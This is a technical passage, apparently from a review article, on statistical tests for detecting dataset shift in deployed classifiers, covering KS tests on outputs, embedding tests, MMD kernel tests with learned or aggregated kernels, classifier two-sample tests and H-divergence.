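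Removing one class is a pure label shift, the case for which Lipton and colleagues designed the method, yet the detection rate was 7% at 200 images, 33% at 500 and 70% at 10,000. These rates follow from the thresholds of the corrected KS tests, which detect a shift only when the gap between distribution functions is at least about 0.12 at 200 images, 0.08 at 500 and 0.024 at 10,000. Removing all of a class that makes up a tenth of the data produces a gap of about 0.10 in the distribution of its predicted probability, so complete removal becomes detectable between 200 and 500 images. Removing half the class produces a gap of 0.047, which is detectable at 10,000 images. Removing a tenth of it produces a gap of 0.009, which is too small to detect even at 10,000. Detecting one of these three cases at 500 images and two at 10,000 would give rates of 33% and 67%, close to the observed 33% and 70%.

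The results also suggest that the tests were stricter than intended. At 10 images, four of the ten shifts produced no alarms in what should be about 120 runs. A test with an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about six alarms in 120 runs even without a shift. One possible cause is the Bonferroni correction, which can be too strict for scores that depend on each other.

Rabanser and colleagues also applied their tests to the original split of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as random, and detected a shift. Many of the images that looked least like the training data were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference did not seem to harm the classifier,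 but anyone who measures false alarms on the original MNIST split will count some correct detections as errors.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reran this benchmark's KS and MMD tests on raw pixels and random projections, and got detection rates that differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. It did not rerun the test on class probabilities.

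### Shifts that leave the outputs unchanged

Suppose a classifier bases its output only on the sum of two measurements. At a new hospital, every patient's first measurement is three units higher and the second three units lower. The sum is unchanged, so every output is too, and no test on the outputs can detect the shift. This could be harmless if the disease also depends only on the sum. But the training data may have contained no patients with such a large difference between the two measurements. If the disease behaves differently in those patients, accuracy can fall sharply while the output distribution stays the same.

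Testing each class probability separately can also miss a shift that changes only which probabilities are high together. Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog, car and truck. On half of the source images, it gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, and on the other half it gives car and truck 0.5 each. On new images, it splits the probability between cat and car half the time and between dog and truck the other half. Each class still has a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, so four separate KS tests can't detect the shift, though a test on whole probability vectors could. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* describes the same problem for tests on individual input features.

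Testing the raw inputs would reveal the hospital shift, but also many irrelevant ones. Pullu and colleagues ran KS tests on the columns of a table with 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Some columns behaved like identifiers, whose values differ between any two periods. The tests raised an alarm in every window, whether or not the researchers had introduced a shift.

How much the blind spot matters depends on the application. The shifts in "Failing Loudly" may have favoured tests on outputs, because rotation and heavy noise tend to disturb the features that a classifier uses. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, studied changes less related to the classifier's task. When they changed the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, KS tests on the outputs of a pneumonia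 classifier detected less than 5% of the shifts, no more than expected from false alarms. When they changed the mix of scanners in a mammography dataset, the same method detected only 25% of shifts with 250 examinations.

### Testing embeddings of pretrained models

A test can also compare embeddings, which are an intermediate step between the raw inputs and the outputs. An embedding is the vector of activations inside a network, usually from its last layer before the output. Roschewitz and colleagues reduced each embedding to 32 principal components and used MMD to compare the samples. On the mammography shifts that the output test mostly missed, embeddings from every trained network they tried gave a detection rate of at least 80% with 250 examinations.

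The choice of network mattered more for changes in the proportion of women. The pneumonia classifier's own embeddings performed poorly, presumably because training on one task discards information irrelevant to it. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected an average of 85% of these shifts with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. A self-supervised network trained on ordinary photographs did as well as, and sometimes better than, one trained on medical images, so a hospital could use a public model.

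When only the share of patients with the disease changed, the ranking reversed. Tests on outputs were clearly best, and tests on embeddings detected less than half of these shifts on average. A single disease accounts for little of the variation between X-rays, but the classifier's output mostly reflects that disease.

Other medical studies have found less benefit from adding image features. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an X-ray experiment in which a test on outputs was nearly as sensitive as one that combined outputs with features from an autoencoder. The findings may be compatible, since the networks that worked best for Roschewitz and colleagues were self-supervised ones of a different kind from an autoencoder.

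More recent results also show a smaller gap. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested BBSD on two current foundation models for tables, TabPFN and TabICL, which make predictions from a labelled dataset without retraining. For images and text, the models' input features were embeddings from pretrained networks such as DINOv2. In windows of 128 inputs, BBSD detected an average of 88% of shifts using class probabilities and 90% using embeddings, across the seven datasets on which accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Embeddings did better on heart-disease records (100% compared with 81%) and worse on a newer set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes (72% compared with 89%).

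On the other seven datasets, where accuracy fell by less or rose, BBSD raised an alarm in 53% of windows when run on probabilities and 63% when run on embeddings. These alarms are correct if the aim is to detect any shift, but a nuisance to someone who cares only about accuracy. On the adult income data, accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift, and both versions still raised an alarm every time.

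Embeddings have many more dimensions than outputs, but this raises the detection threshold only modestly. With a window of 16 and a Bonferroni correction, the gap required for a KS test to detect a shift rises from about 0.42 for ten probabilities to about 0.53 for the 512 features in the last layer of a ResNet-18. The choice of statistic can matter too. The Cramér–von Mises test, which did well on the aerial photographs of Almansour and Tonguz, averages the squared gaps between the distribution functions instead of taking the largest. On the same features, a test based on the Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift in windows of 16.

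A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can test both outputs and embeddings. Roschewitz and colleagues combined the KS tests on each class probability with one MMD test on self-supervised embeddings, using a Bonferroni correction across all the tests. With 1,000 images, this combination detected nearly every kind of shift they tried more than 80% of the time. When there are many classes, the extra test requires only a slightly larger window. Going from ten tests to eleven, for example, increases it by about 2%.

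## Kernel tests, from maximum mean discrepancy to learned kernels

Separate tests on each class probability or feature can miss a change in how the features vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Roschewitz and colleagues used on image embeddings, compares whole vectors and can detect such a change. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) set out the version that most later work builds on.

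### Similarity within and between samples

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that expresses the similarity of two inputs as a number. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. For every valid kernel there is a feature map φ, which turns each input into a vector, possibly an infinitely long one, so that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The mean embedding of P is the average of these vectors, μ_P = E_P[φ(X)]. Nobody has to compute φ in practice, because the mean embedding is also a function whose value at a point t is the average similarity between t and inputs from P.

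MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring and expanding it gives

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent inputs from P, and Y and Y′ are independent inputs from Q. So MMD² is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference in mean between P and Q over a class of smooth functions that the kernel determines.

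Whether an MMD of zero implies that P and Q are the same depends on the kernel. With k(x, y) = x · y, MMD compares only the means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also captures variances, but as Gretton and colleagues note, it can't separate two distributions that differ only in kurtosis, which reflects how heavy their tails are. A kernel is called characteristic if zero MMD implies P = Q. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, and *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) lists two other common families. However, this property concerns the full distributions, and on a small window a characteristic kernel can still have almost no power against a particular shift.

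To estimate MMD² from m reference points x₁, …, x_m and n window points y₁, …, y_n, we replace each expectation with an average:

MMD²_u = Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) / m(m − 1) + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j) / mn.

The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, because including it would inflate the estimate. The result is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true MMD² over repeated samples, and it can be negative. The window needs at least two inputs, because one input has no pairs.

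Suppose the reference set is {0, 1}, the window is {2, 3}, and σ = 1. Within each sample the points are one unit apart, so their similarity is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. Between the samples, the similarities are 0.135 for 0 and 2, 0.011 for 0 and 3, 0.607 for 1 and 2, and 0.135 for 1 and 3, with an average of 0.222. The estimate is therefore

MMD²_u = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

This is large for a quantity that can't exceed 2 with a Gaussian kernel, but it isn't significant. There are only six ways to choose which two of the four points form the window, and swapping the two samples leaves the estimate unchanged, so the six divisions give three values, each twice: 0.77, −0.12 when {0, 3} is compared with {1, 2}, and −0.64 when {0, 2} is compared with {1, 3}. Two of the six divisions give the observed 0.77, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. No four points divided into two pairs could give a lower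 p-value, even if the window were {2,000, 2,001}.

The difference between the two estimated mean embeddings, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, can also help explain an alarm. Its value at a point t is t's average similarity to the reference set minus t's average similarity to the window. In the example, it is 0.73 at t = 0, zero at t = 1.5 and −0.73 at t = 3. Ranking the window's inputs by this value shows which of them look least like source data.

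### Thresholds and computing cost

Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that holds for every distribution, so it needs no resampling. For two samples of m points each and a Gaussian kernel, their test reports a shift at the 5% level only if a slightly biased estimate of MMD exceeds 3.45 × √(2/m). With 11 or fewer points in each sample, this threshold is higher than the largest possible MMD, so the test can never report a shift.

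The universal threshold was also far too strict at 25 points. The researchers compared healthy tissue with tumours, using 25 tissue samples from each group and 12,600 measurements of gene activity per sample. MMD detected none of the differences with the universal threshold, but it detected 99% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, when the researchers set the threshold by resampling the pooled data. On cancer subtypes, again with 25 samples in each group, the resampled version detected every difference. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.9%, which suggests that the bootstrap they used for resampling was inaccurate at that sample size. A permutation test avoids this problem when the points are exchangeable.

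The time needed to compute MMD grows with (m + n)², because the estimate uses every pair of points. With 10,000 reference points and a window of 20, there are about 50 million pairs. About 99.6% of these lie within the reference set and need computing only once. Each new window adds about 200,000 pairs. The permutations can also be computed quickly if the program stores each point's total similarity to all the others. For each shuffled window of 20, it then needs only the 190 pairs inside that window and can find the other sums by subtraction. The computing time per window still grows with the size of the reference set.

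A faster version, also from Gretton and colleagues, uses each point only once. It computes a small MMD estimate from two points in each sample, repeats this with new points, and averages the results. Its running time grows in proportion to the sample size, but the estimate is noisier. It also needs samples of equal size, so with a window of 20 points it would average ten terms and ignore all but 20 of the reference points. Gretton and colleagues recommend the version that uses all pairs when data are scarce.

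### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth is far too small, every similarity is close to zero and the test has almost nothing to compare. A bandwidth that is far too large makes every similarity close to one, and the small differences that remain depend mainly on the means, so the test can miss a change in spread or shape.

The usual default is the median rule, which sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the median distance is 1.5. Using the pooled sample doesn't affect the false-alarm rate of a permutation test, because shuffling points between the two samples leaves the pooled sample, and therefore σ, unchanged. With 10,000 reference points and 20 new ones, however, nearly all the distances are between reference points, so σ reflects the scale of the reference data, and the shift may occur on a different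 scale.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an artificial dataset. Under P, the data form nine round clusters in a square grid. Neighbouring centres are one unit apart, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.17 in every direction. Under Q, the centres are the same, but four clusters stretch along one diagonal and four along the other. The median distance between two points is about 1.45, more than eight times the spread within a cluster. A Gaussian kernel with this distance as its bandwidth gives two typical points from the same cluster a similarity of about 0.97, so the change in shape barely affects the kernel's values. A smaller bandwidth helps, but a Gaussian kernel still treats all directions alike, and the informative direction here differs between clusters.

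The median rule can also fail for smooth data with heavier tails than a normal distribution. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) applied a Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with distance, to Laplace-distributed data in d dimensions. The median rule chose a bandwidth that grew like √d, but bandwidths that grew like d or d² gave more power. Part of the failure may come from using two different distances. In their derivation, the kernel uses the sum of the absolute differences across coordinates, while the median is of straight-line distances. The median of the sums would grow like d, close to the best bandwidth in their formula, so it seems sensible to compute the median with the kernel's own distance.

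### Why power falls with dimension

The error in estimating MMD has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the dimension of the data. According to Reddi and colleagues, this bound helped create the belief that kernel tests work well in high dimensions. But an estimate can be accurate in absolute terms and still be too noisy to distinguish a small MMD from zero.

Simulations can show power falling or barely changing as dimensions are added, depending on how the shift changes with them. Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean zero and unit variance in every coordinate. Under Q, the mean could move by one unit in the first coordinate only, or by one unit in all of them. For a fair comparison, Reddi and colleagues propose holding constant the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence a single input provides, on average, for telling the two distributions apart. For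 these normal distributions, it is half the squared distance between the means. Moving one coordinate gives a divergence of 0.5 in any dimension, while moving all of them gives 0.5 in one dimension and 50 in a hundred. They report that Gretton and colleagues had moved every coordinate in a simulation where power barely fell. When Reddi and colleagues held the divergence constant, power fell as the dimension grew at every bandwidth they tried, whether the shift was in the mean or in the variance.

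They explain this through the size of MMD itself. If the mean moves by a distance δ and each coordinate has standard deviation s, a Gaussian kernel with the median rule gives approximately

MMD² ≈ δ² / (e s² (d + 2)).

For a shift of one standard deviation, MMD² is 0.031 in ten dimensions and 0.0036 in a hundred. This shrinkage alone can't explain a loss of power, because power depends on the size of MMD² relative to the noise in its estimate. Multiplying a kernel by 100, for example, makes MMD² 100 times larger without changing the test.

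A simpler test shows how that ratio changes with dimension. In many dimensions, most pairs of points are about equally far apart, and the Gaussian kernel with the median rule is then almost a linear function of squared distance. The MMD test therefore behaves much like a test of the squared distance between the two sample means. If the reference set is unlimited and the features are independent and normal with unit variance, then without a shift, n times this squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and standard deviation √(2d). A mean shift of size δ adds nδ² on average, whatever the dimension. To detect a shift of one standard deviation with 80% power, the test needs 8 inputs when d = 1, 17 when d = 10, 41 when d = 100 and 117 when d = 1,000. In high dimensions, the required window grows roughly in proportion to √d.

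The microarray result, with 25 samples and 12,600 dimensions, is consistent with this. Tumours probably differ from healthy tissue in the activity of many genes at once, so the distance between the means is large. A new scanner may also change most of the pixels in an image. Holding the KL divergence constant is reasonable for judging a test, but it describes shifts that stay the same size while the number of irrelevant features grows. For such shifts, reducing the dimension first can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, if the reduction keeps the features that change.

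### Learning the kernel from data

Liu and colleagues address both the fixed shape of the Gaussian kernel and the irrelevant features by training a neural network as part of the kernel. Their deep kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here the network φ turns an input into a vector of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network, ε and both bandwidths. If the network maps two very different inputs to the same features, κ is 1, but q still keeps their similarity low. Because ε is positive, the whole kernel is characteristic even when training has produced a poor network, so with enough data the test can still detect any shift.

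Training maximises an estimate of

J = MMD² / σ_J,

where σ_J measures the noise in the estimate of MMD² when there is a shift. The estimate's standard deviation is approximately σ_J/√n for two samples of n points. The ratio comes from a large-sample approximation to the test's power,

power ≈ Φ(√n J − r / (√n σ_J)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and r is the threshold for n times the estimate. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the kernel with the highest J is approximately the most powerful. In small samples the second term matters too, and a kernel with a lower J could have more power. Maximising MMD alone would not work well, since it would reward kernels that increase the noise as much as the signal.

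Liu and colleagues split both samples, train the kernel on one part and run an ordinary permutation test on the other, because retraining the network for every permutation would be slow. The table compares their test with one that uses a Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth they chose by the same criterion, and with a test of a domain classifier's accuracy.

| Samples compared | Size of each test sample | Deep kernel | Gaussian kernel | Domain classifier |
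|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits | 200 | 56% | 19% | 19% |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | over 99% | 36% | 65% |
| Real and generated digits | 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 74% | 32% | 45% |
| Collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 1,000 | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| Collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 5,000 | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| Collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

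*Power at a 5% false-alarm rate in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Each test also needed training samples of the same size, or of 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.*

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs meant to reproduce the distribution of the CIFAR-10 test images. Classifiers are less accurate on it, but its creators had found no significant difference in the images with a domain classifier. The deep kernel test detected a difference in about three quarters of the runs. Its advantage was much smaller on the physics data, which have only four numbers per collision. An adjustable bandwidth may already be flexible enough for such data.

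Someone with only one window of data would need more samples than these sizes suggest, because training and validation need their own data. In the first row, the researchers used 200 generated digits for training, another 200 for each test, and a validation set of the same size to choose settings such as the learning rate. Their theory suggests that the best share of the data to use for training falls as the total grows, but it doesn't give the exact share.

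Both the kernel and the training criterion contributed to the gain. Liu and colleagues compared several tests built on the same network, using 400 digits per sample. A test based on classification accuracy had 65% power. Using a deep kernel trained with an ordinary classification loss raised power to 80%, and training the kernel to maximise J instead raised it to over 99%.

Small windows leave few points for training the kernel, and with too few, the estimate of J is poor and the kernel overfits (*Meta Two-Sample Testing*, 2021). Splitting a window of 20 in half, for example, leaves ten points from Q to train a whole network. One alternative is to take the features from a network trained on something else, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with self-supervised embeddings. The entire window is then available for the test, but as Liu and colleagues point out, such features help only if they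 capture the differences between P and Q, which is hard to know in advance.

### Choosing among kernels without splitting the window

One can also fix a short list of kernels beforehand, such as Gaussian kernels with six bandwidths, and use the same data to select a kernel and run the test. Reporting only the best result would cause too many false alarms, so *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) corrects for the selection by raising the threshold.

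Suppose two kernels give independent statistics, each with a standard normal distribution when there is no shift. Either one alone would need to exceed 1.645 to be significant at the 5% level. If we choose the larger and the other is 1.0, we already know that the chosen one exceeds 1.0. The correct threshold is then 2.41, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in 5% of cases where it is above 1.0. Kübler and colleagues extend this reasoning to correlated statistics and to weighted combinations of kernels, with weights learned from the full sample.

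In their experiments, this approach had at least as much power as splitting the data, whatever share the split reserved for training. The best share varied. With one kernel there is nothing to learn, so any data reserved for training are wasted. With six kernels, reserving 10% for training was too little on some problems and 80% was too much. They conclude that the best share generally can't be known in advance.

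The correction assumes that the statistics are jointly normal, which is only approximately true, and only in large samples. Kübler and colleagues obtain this approximate normality with the fast version of MMD, which uses each data point only once. They say the method suits plentiful data and limited computing power, and suggest considering other approaches when computing power isn't the constraint. With a small window, neither the nominal false-alarm rate nor the gain in power is guaranteed.

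Two other methods keep the all-pairs version of MMD and set their thresholds by resampling. MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, runs a test for each kernel and reports a shift if any test statistic exceeds its threshold. A Bonferroni correction would be too strict because kernels with neighbouring bandwidths give similar results. In *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), the test for kernel s has a weight w_s and a false-alarm rate of u × w_s. If the weights add up to one, setting u to 5% gives a weighted Bonferroni correction. MMDAgg instead searches for the largest u that keeps the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure at 5%.

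MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, combines the kernels into one statistic before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives its basic form for r equally weighted kernels as

FUSE = (1/λ) log[(1/r) Σ_k exp(λ MMD²_k)].

This is a soft maximum. If three kernels give estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, the plain average is 0.043. FUSE is 0.044 with λ = 1 and 0.089 with λ = 100, so a larger λ gives the kernel with the largest estimate more influence. A plain maximum would tend to rise with every kernel added, even irrelevant ones. The scale of MMD also varies with the bandwidth, so a kernel could dominate just because its values are large. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) uses a variant that divides each kernel's estimate by a measure of how large that kernel's values typically are.

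Because MMD-FUSE is a permutation test, its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% for a window of any size, as long as the points are exchangeable and shuffling them doesn't change the list of kernels. Bandwidths based on distances in the pooled sample meet the second condition. The same kind of argument applies to MMDAgg, though its software also has to estimate u from a finite number of resamples. Controlling false alarms doesn't guarantee either method any particular power on a small window, and their p-values have the same lower limit as those of any other permutation test.

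The MMDAgg software can use a wild bootstrap only when the two samples are the same size, because the method pairs the points and gives each pair a random sign. With 20 new inputs and 1,000 reference points, it has to use permutations instead. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) includes MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE as baselines, with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples for MMDAgg and one set of 1,999 for MMD-FUSE. There may be better ways to combine kernels than averaging over them. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* proposes a combination based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the kernels' statistics, and reports more power than MMDAgg against several kinds of shift.

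Which kernels are on the list still matters. Kübler and colleagues constructed two distributions that only one of five polynomial kernels could tell apart. Adding that kernel to the list raised the power of their test, and then adding an uninformative one lowered it again. A list of Gaussian bandwidths on raw images also can't reproduce what a deep kernel learns, since every kernel on it treats all pixels alike. For a small window, a few bandwidths on a pretrained network's embeddings seem a better choice.

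## Tests that train a model on both samples

One can train a model on the reference set and the window, instead of relying on a pretrained network's embeddings, and use the model's performance as the test statistic. The model can be a domain classifier, or it can perform an ordinary task such as reconstructing its inputs. In the second case, the user checks whether one model fits both samples as well as two separate models would.

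### The classifier two-sample test

If P and Q are the same, no classifier can do better than chance at predicting which sample a fresh point came from. Jerome Friedman proposed a test based on this idea in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab worked out its properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The user labels n reference points 0 and n window points 1, shuffles them together and holds some out. A binary classifier trained on the rest then predicts which sample each held-out point came from, and the test statistic is the share it gets right.

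Without a shift, each held-out answer is as good as a coin flip. The p-value is therefore the probability that a fair coin gives at least as many heads as the classifier gave correct answers. Now suppose there is a shift and the classifier is right with probability ½ + ε. With n_h held-out points and a 5% false-alarm rate, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation is

power ≈ Φ[(ε√n_h − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)],

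where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 0.82 is half of the usual 1.645. For 80% power, the formula gives about 152 held-out points at an accuracy of 60% and about 37 at 70%.

If half of all points are used for training, holding out 37 points requires a window of 37 points and 37 reference points. When a score is normally distributed with equal spread in both samples, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a difference in means of 1.05 standard deviations. A test that used the right score from the start, with a large reference set, could detect a shift of this size with a window of only 6 points.

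The formula is also too optimistic for small windows. A window of 10 and 10 reference points leave 10 held-out points after the split. A fair coin gives at least 8 heads out of 10 in 5.5% of cases and at least 9 in 1.1%, so a test at the 5% level requires 9 correct answers. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% achieves this with probability

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.149,

or about 15%. The approximation gives 34%, because it puts the threshold at 7.6 correct answers and no classifier can get 7.6 answers right. Even 15% assumes that ten training points are enough to reach 70% accuracy. It is not surprising that the domain classifier in "Failing Loudly" detected almost nothing at 10 or 20 images. With four held-out points the test can never report a shift, since a perfect score has a p-value of 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

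Holding out more points for the test leaves fewer for training the classifier. A simple classifier, such as a linear one, needs few training examples, so more can be held out, but it may miss the shift. A flexible classifier can detect more kinds of shift but needs more training data.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small window. With five folds, the user trains five classifiers, each on 16 of the 20 points, and tests each on the other four, so every point gets a held-out prediction. If the 20 predictions were independent, a classifier with 70% accuracy would give the test 42% power instead of 15%. But the five training sets overlap, so the predictions aren't independent and the binomial formula doesn't give a valid p-value. A permutation test gives a valid p-value but repeats all the training for each shuffle, so 199 shuffles require training about a thousand small models.

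### Using scores instead of right-or-wrong counts

Most classifiers output a probability, and counting correct answers discards most of that information. A window point given a 51% probability of coming from the window counts as much as one given 95%.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains what these probabilities are worth. Let f(x) be the probability, according to the classifier, that x came from the window. With equally large samples, the ideal classifier has f(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so its odds are

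f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = q(x) / p(x).

With unequal samples, the odds differ from this ratio only by a known constant factor. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two fully specified distributions has more power than one based on it. A test that sums the log odds therefore approximates the best possible test, and the approximation improves with the classifier. In the example above, the 95% point adds 2.94 to the sum and the 51% point adds only 0.04.

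The benefit of testing the average score instead of accuracy depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normal and the shift moves their mean by one standard deviation, a test of accuracy needs about 40 held-out points for 80% power, while a test of the average score needs 25. With only 10 held-out points and an accuracy of 70%, testing the average score raises power from 15% to a little over 40%. Much of that gain comes from using the full 5% false-alarm rate allowed. The accuracy test requires at least 9 correct out of 10, which gives a false-alarm rate of only 1.1%.

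Scores also make it easier to use a large reference set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab assume that the two samples are the same size. With 10,000 reference points and a window of 20, a classifier that labeled every point "reference" would be right 99.8% of the time, so accuracy would be uninformative. The user can instead compare the average score of the held-out window points with the average for thousands of held-out reference points. In the example with five held-out window points, this raises power to about 76% if the classifier is equally good.

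The gains in published benchmarks have been smaller. *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) reports results on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which compares real and generated digits. Using the classifier's log odds instead of its accuracy raised power from 19% to 23% with 200 digits per sample, and from 65% to 71% with 400. A classifier trained on few digits probably gives poor probability estimates, which would limit the benefit.

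### What a domain classifier picks up

A classifier test can have high power at moderate sample sizes when the two samples are very different. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared articles from different fields of machine learning and neuroscience, such as deep learning and learning theory, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. With test sets of 138 to 394 articles and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier test detected the difference in all 500 runs for each of the five pairs of fields. An MMD test that used all pairs of points detected it in 88% to 100% of runs. According to the formula, an accuracy of about 70% should be enough to detect the difference this reliably, even with 138 held-out articles.

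An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) gives an example in which the classifier's accuracy is 0.5 even though the data clearly differ from a model of them. This happens if there are too few data points or if the network is a poor choice for the data. The same two samples can therefore look identical or different depending on the architecture and training settings. A user can check a set-up by deliberately altering some reference data and seeing whether the classifier detects the change at the intended window size.

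The classifier can also tell the samples apart by a difference that doesn't matter. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with the output of image generators, their tests separated the two almost perfectly, however good or bad the generated images looked. The generators had left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels, which was enough to distinguish them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then ran the tests on features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs instead of on pixels, which let them rank the generators. A hospital could have the same problem if a software update changed how its scanner compresses images.

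The domain classifier makes the cause of a difference between the samples easier to find. The held-out points it classifies correctly with the most confidence show which inputs are typical of the new data, and its weights can show where the samples differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's network, trained to distinguish photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, relied on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips.

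### Two measures called H-divergence

The name "H-divergence" has two meanings, and both appear in the literature on distribution shift. The older one comes from Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, who worked on changes in data streams in 2004. Ben-David and colleagues later used it in domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from one distribution to another. There, H is a class of hypotheses, meaning a set of binary classifiers such as all those with a flat boundary. For each classifier in the set, take the share of source inputs that it labels positive and the share of target inputs that it labels positive. The H-divergence is the largest difference between these two shares that any classifier in the set achieves. (Ben-David and colleagues multiply this by two.)

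This difference can be converted to the accuracy of a domain classifier. If the best classifier in the set labels 70% of target inputs and 30% of source inputs positive, the difference is 0.4, and the same classifier distinguishes target from source inputs with 70% accuracy on samples of equal size. In general, if the set also contains each classifier's opposite, the best accuracy on such samples is one half plus half the difference.

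Zhao and colleagues propose a different measure, in which H stands for an entropy. It compares how well a decision-maker can do on P, on Q and on an equal mixture of the two. From here on, H-divergence refers to this measure, as it does in the review by Stolte and colleagues.

### The lowest loss of any action

Suppose a decision-maker has to choose a single action a before seeing an input x, and then suffers a loss ℓ(x, a). The H-entropy of a distribution is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves:

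H(P) = min over a of E_P[ℓ(X, a)].

With squared loss, ℓ(x, a) = (x − a)², the action a is a guess at the value of x. The best guess is the mean, and its expected loss, the H-entropy, is the variance. The action can also be a whole model, such as a probability distribution. With the loss −log a(x), the best action is P itself, and the H-entropy is Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory.

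Let M be the mixture that draws from P and Q with equal probability. One action for the mixture can never beat, on average, a separate action for each distribution, because the decision-maker with two actions could always choose the same one twice. Zhao and colleagues use the excess loss to measure the difference between P and Q. They define the H-Jensen–Shannon divergence as

D_JS = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

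and the H-Min divergence as

D_Min = H(M) − min[H(P), H(Q)].

The paper's example is the effect of climate change on farming. P is the weather from 1981 to 1999, Q is the weather from 2000 to 2019, and the actions are crops. The H-Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average yearly loss from growing one crop throughout instead of the best crop for each period. If the weather has changed but the best crop is the same, the divergence is zero.

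With squared loss, both forms can be computed from the variances of P, Q and their mixture. If P and Q have means 0 and 1 and both have variance 1, the mixture has mean 0.5 and variance 1.25. Both forms give 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. If the means are equal and the variances are 1 and 4, the mixture has variance 2.5. The H-Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, while the H-Min divergence is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

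The second case contradicts a proposition in the paper. Zhao and colleagues state that every divergence in their family is positive if and only if P and Q have no best action in common. Here the common mean is the best action for both, yet the H-Min divergence is 1.5. The proposition does hold for the H-Jensen–Shannon form. A little algebra shows how the two are related:

D_Min = D_JS + ½|H(P) − H(Q)|.

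The H-Min divergence also detects a change in how difficult the data are, even when the best action stays the same. That may be an advantage in a shift detector, but the H-Jensen–Shannon form is better for a user who wants to ignore changes that don't affect decisions.

### MMD and Jensen–Shannon divergence as special cases

With the loss −log a(x) and no restriction on a, the H-Jensen–Shannon divergence is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its parts. It also equals the difference between ln 2, the log loss of a classifier that gives every point a 50% probability, and the log loss of an ideal domain classifier.

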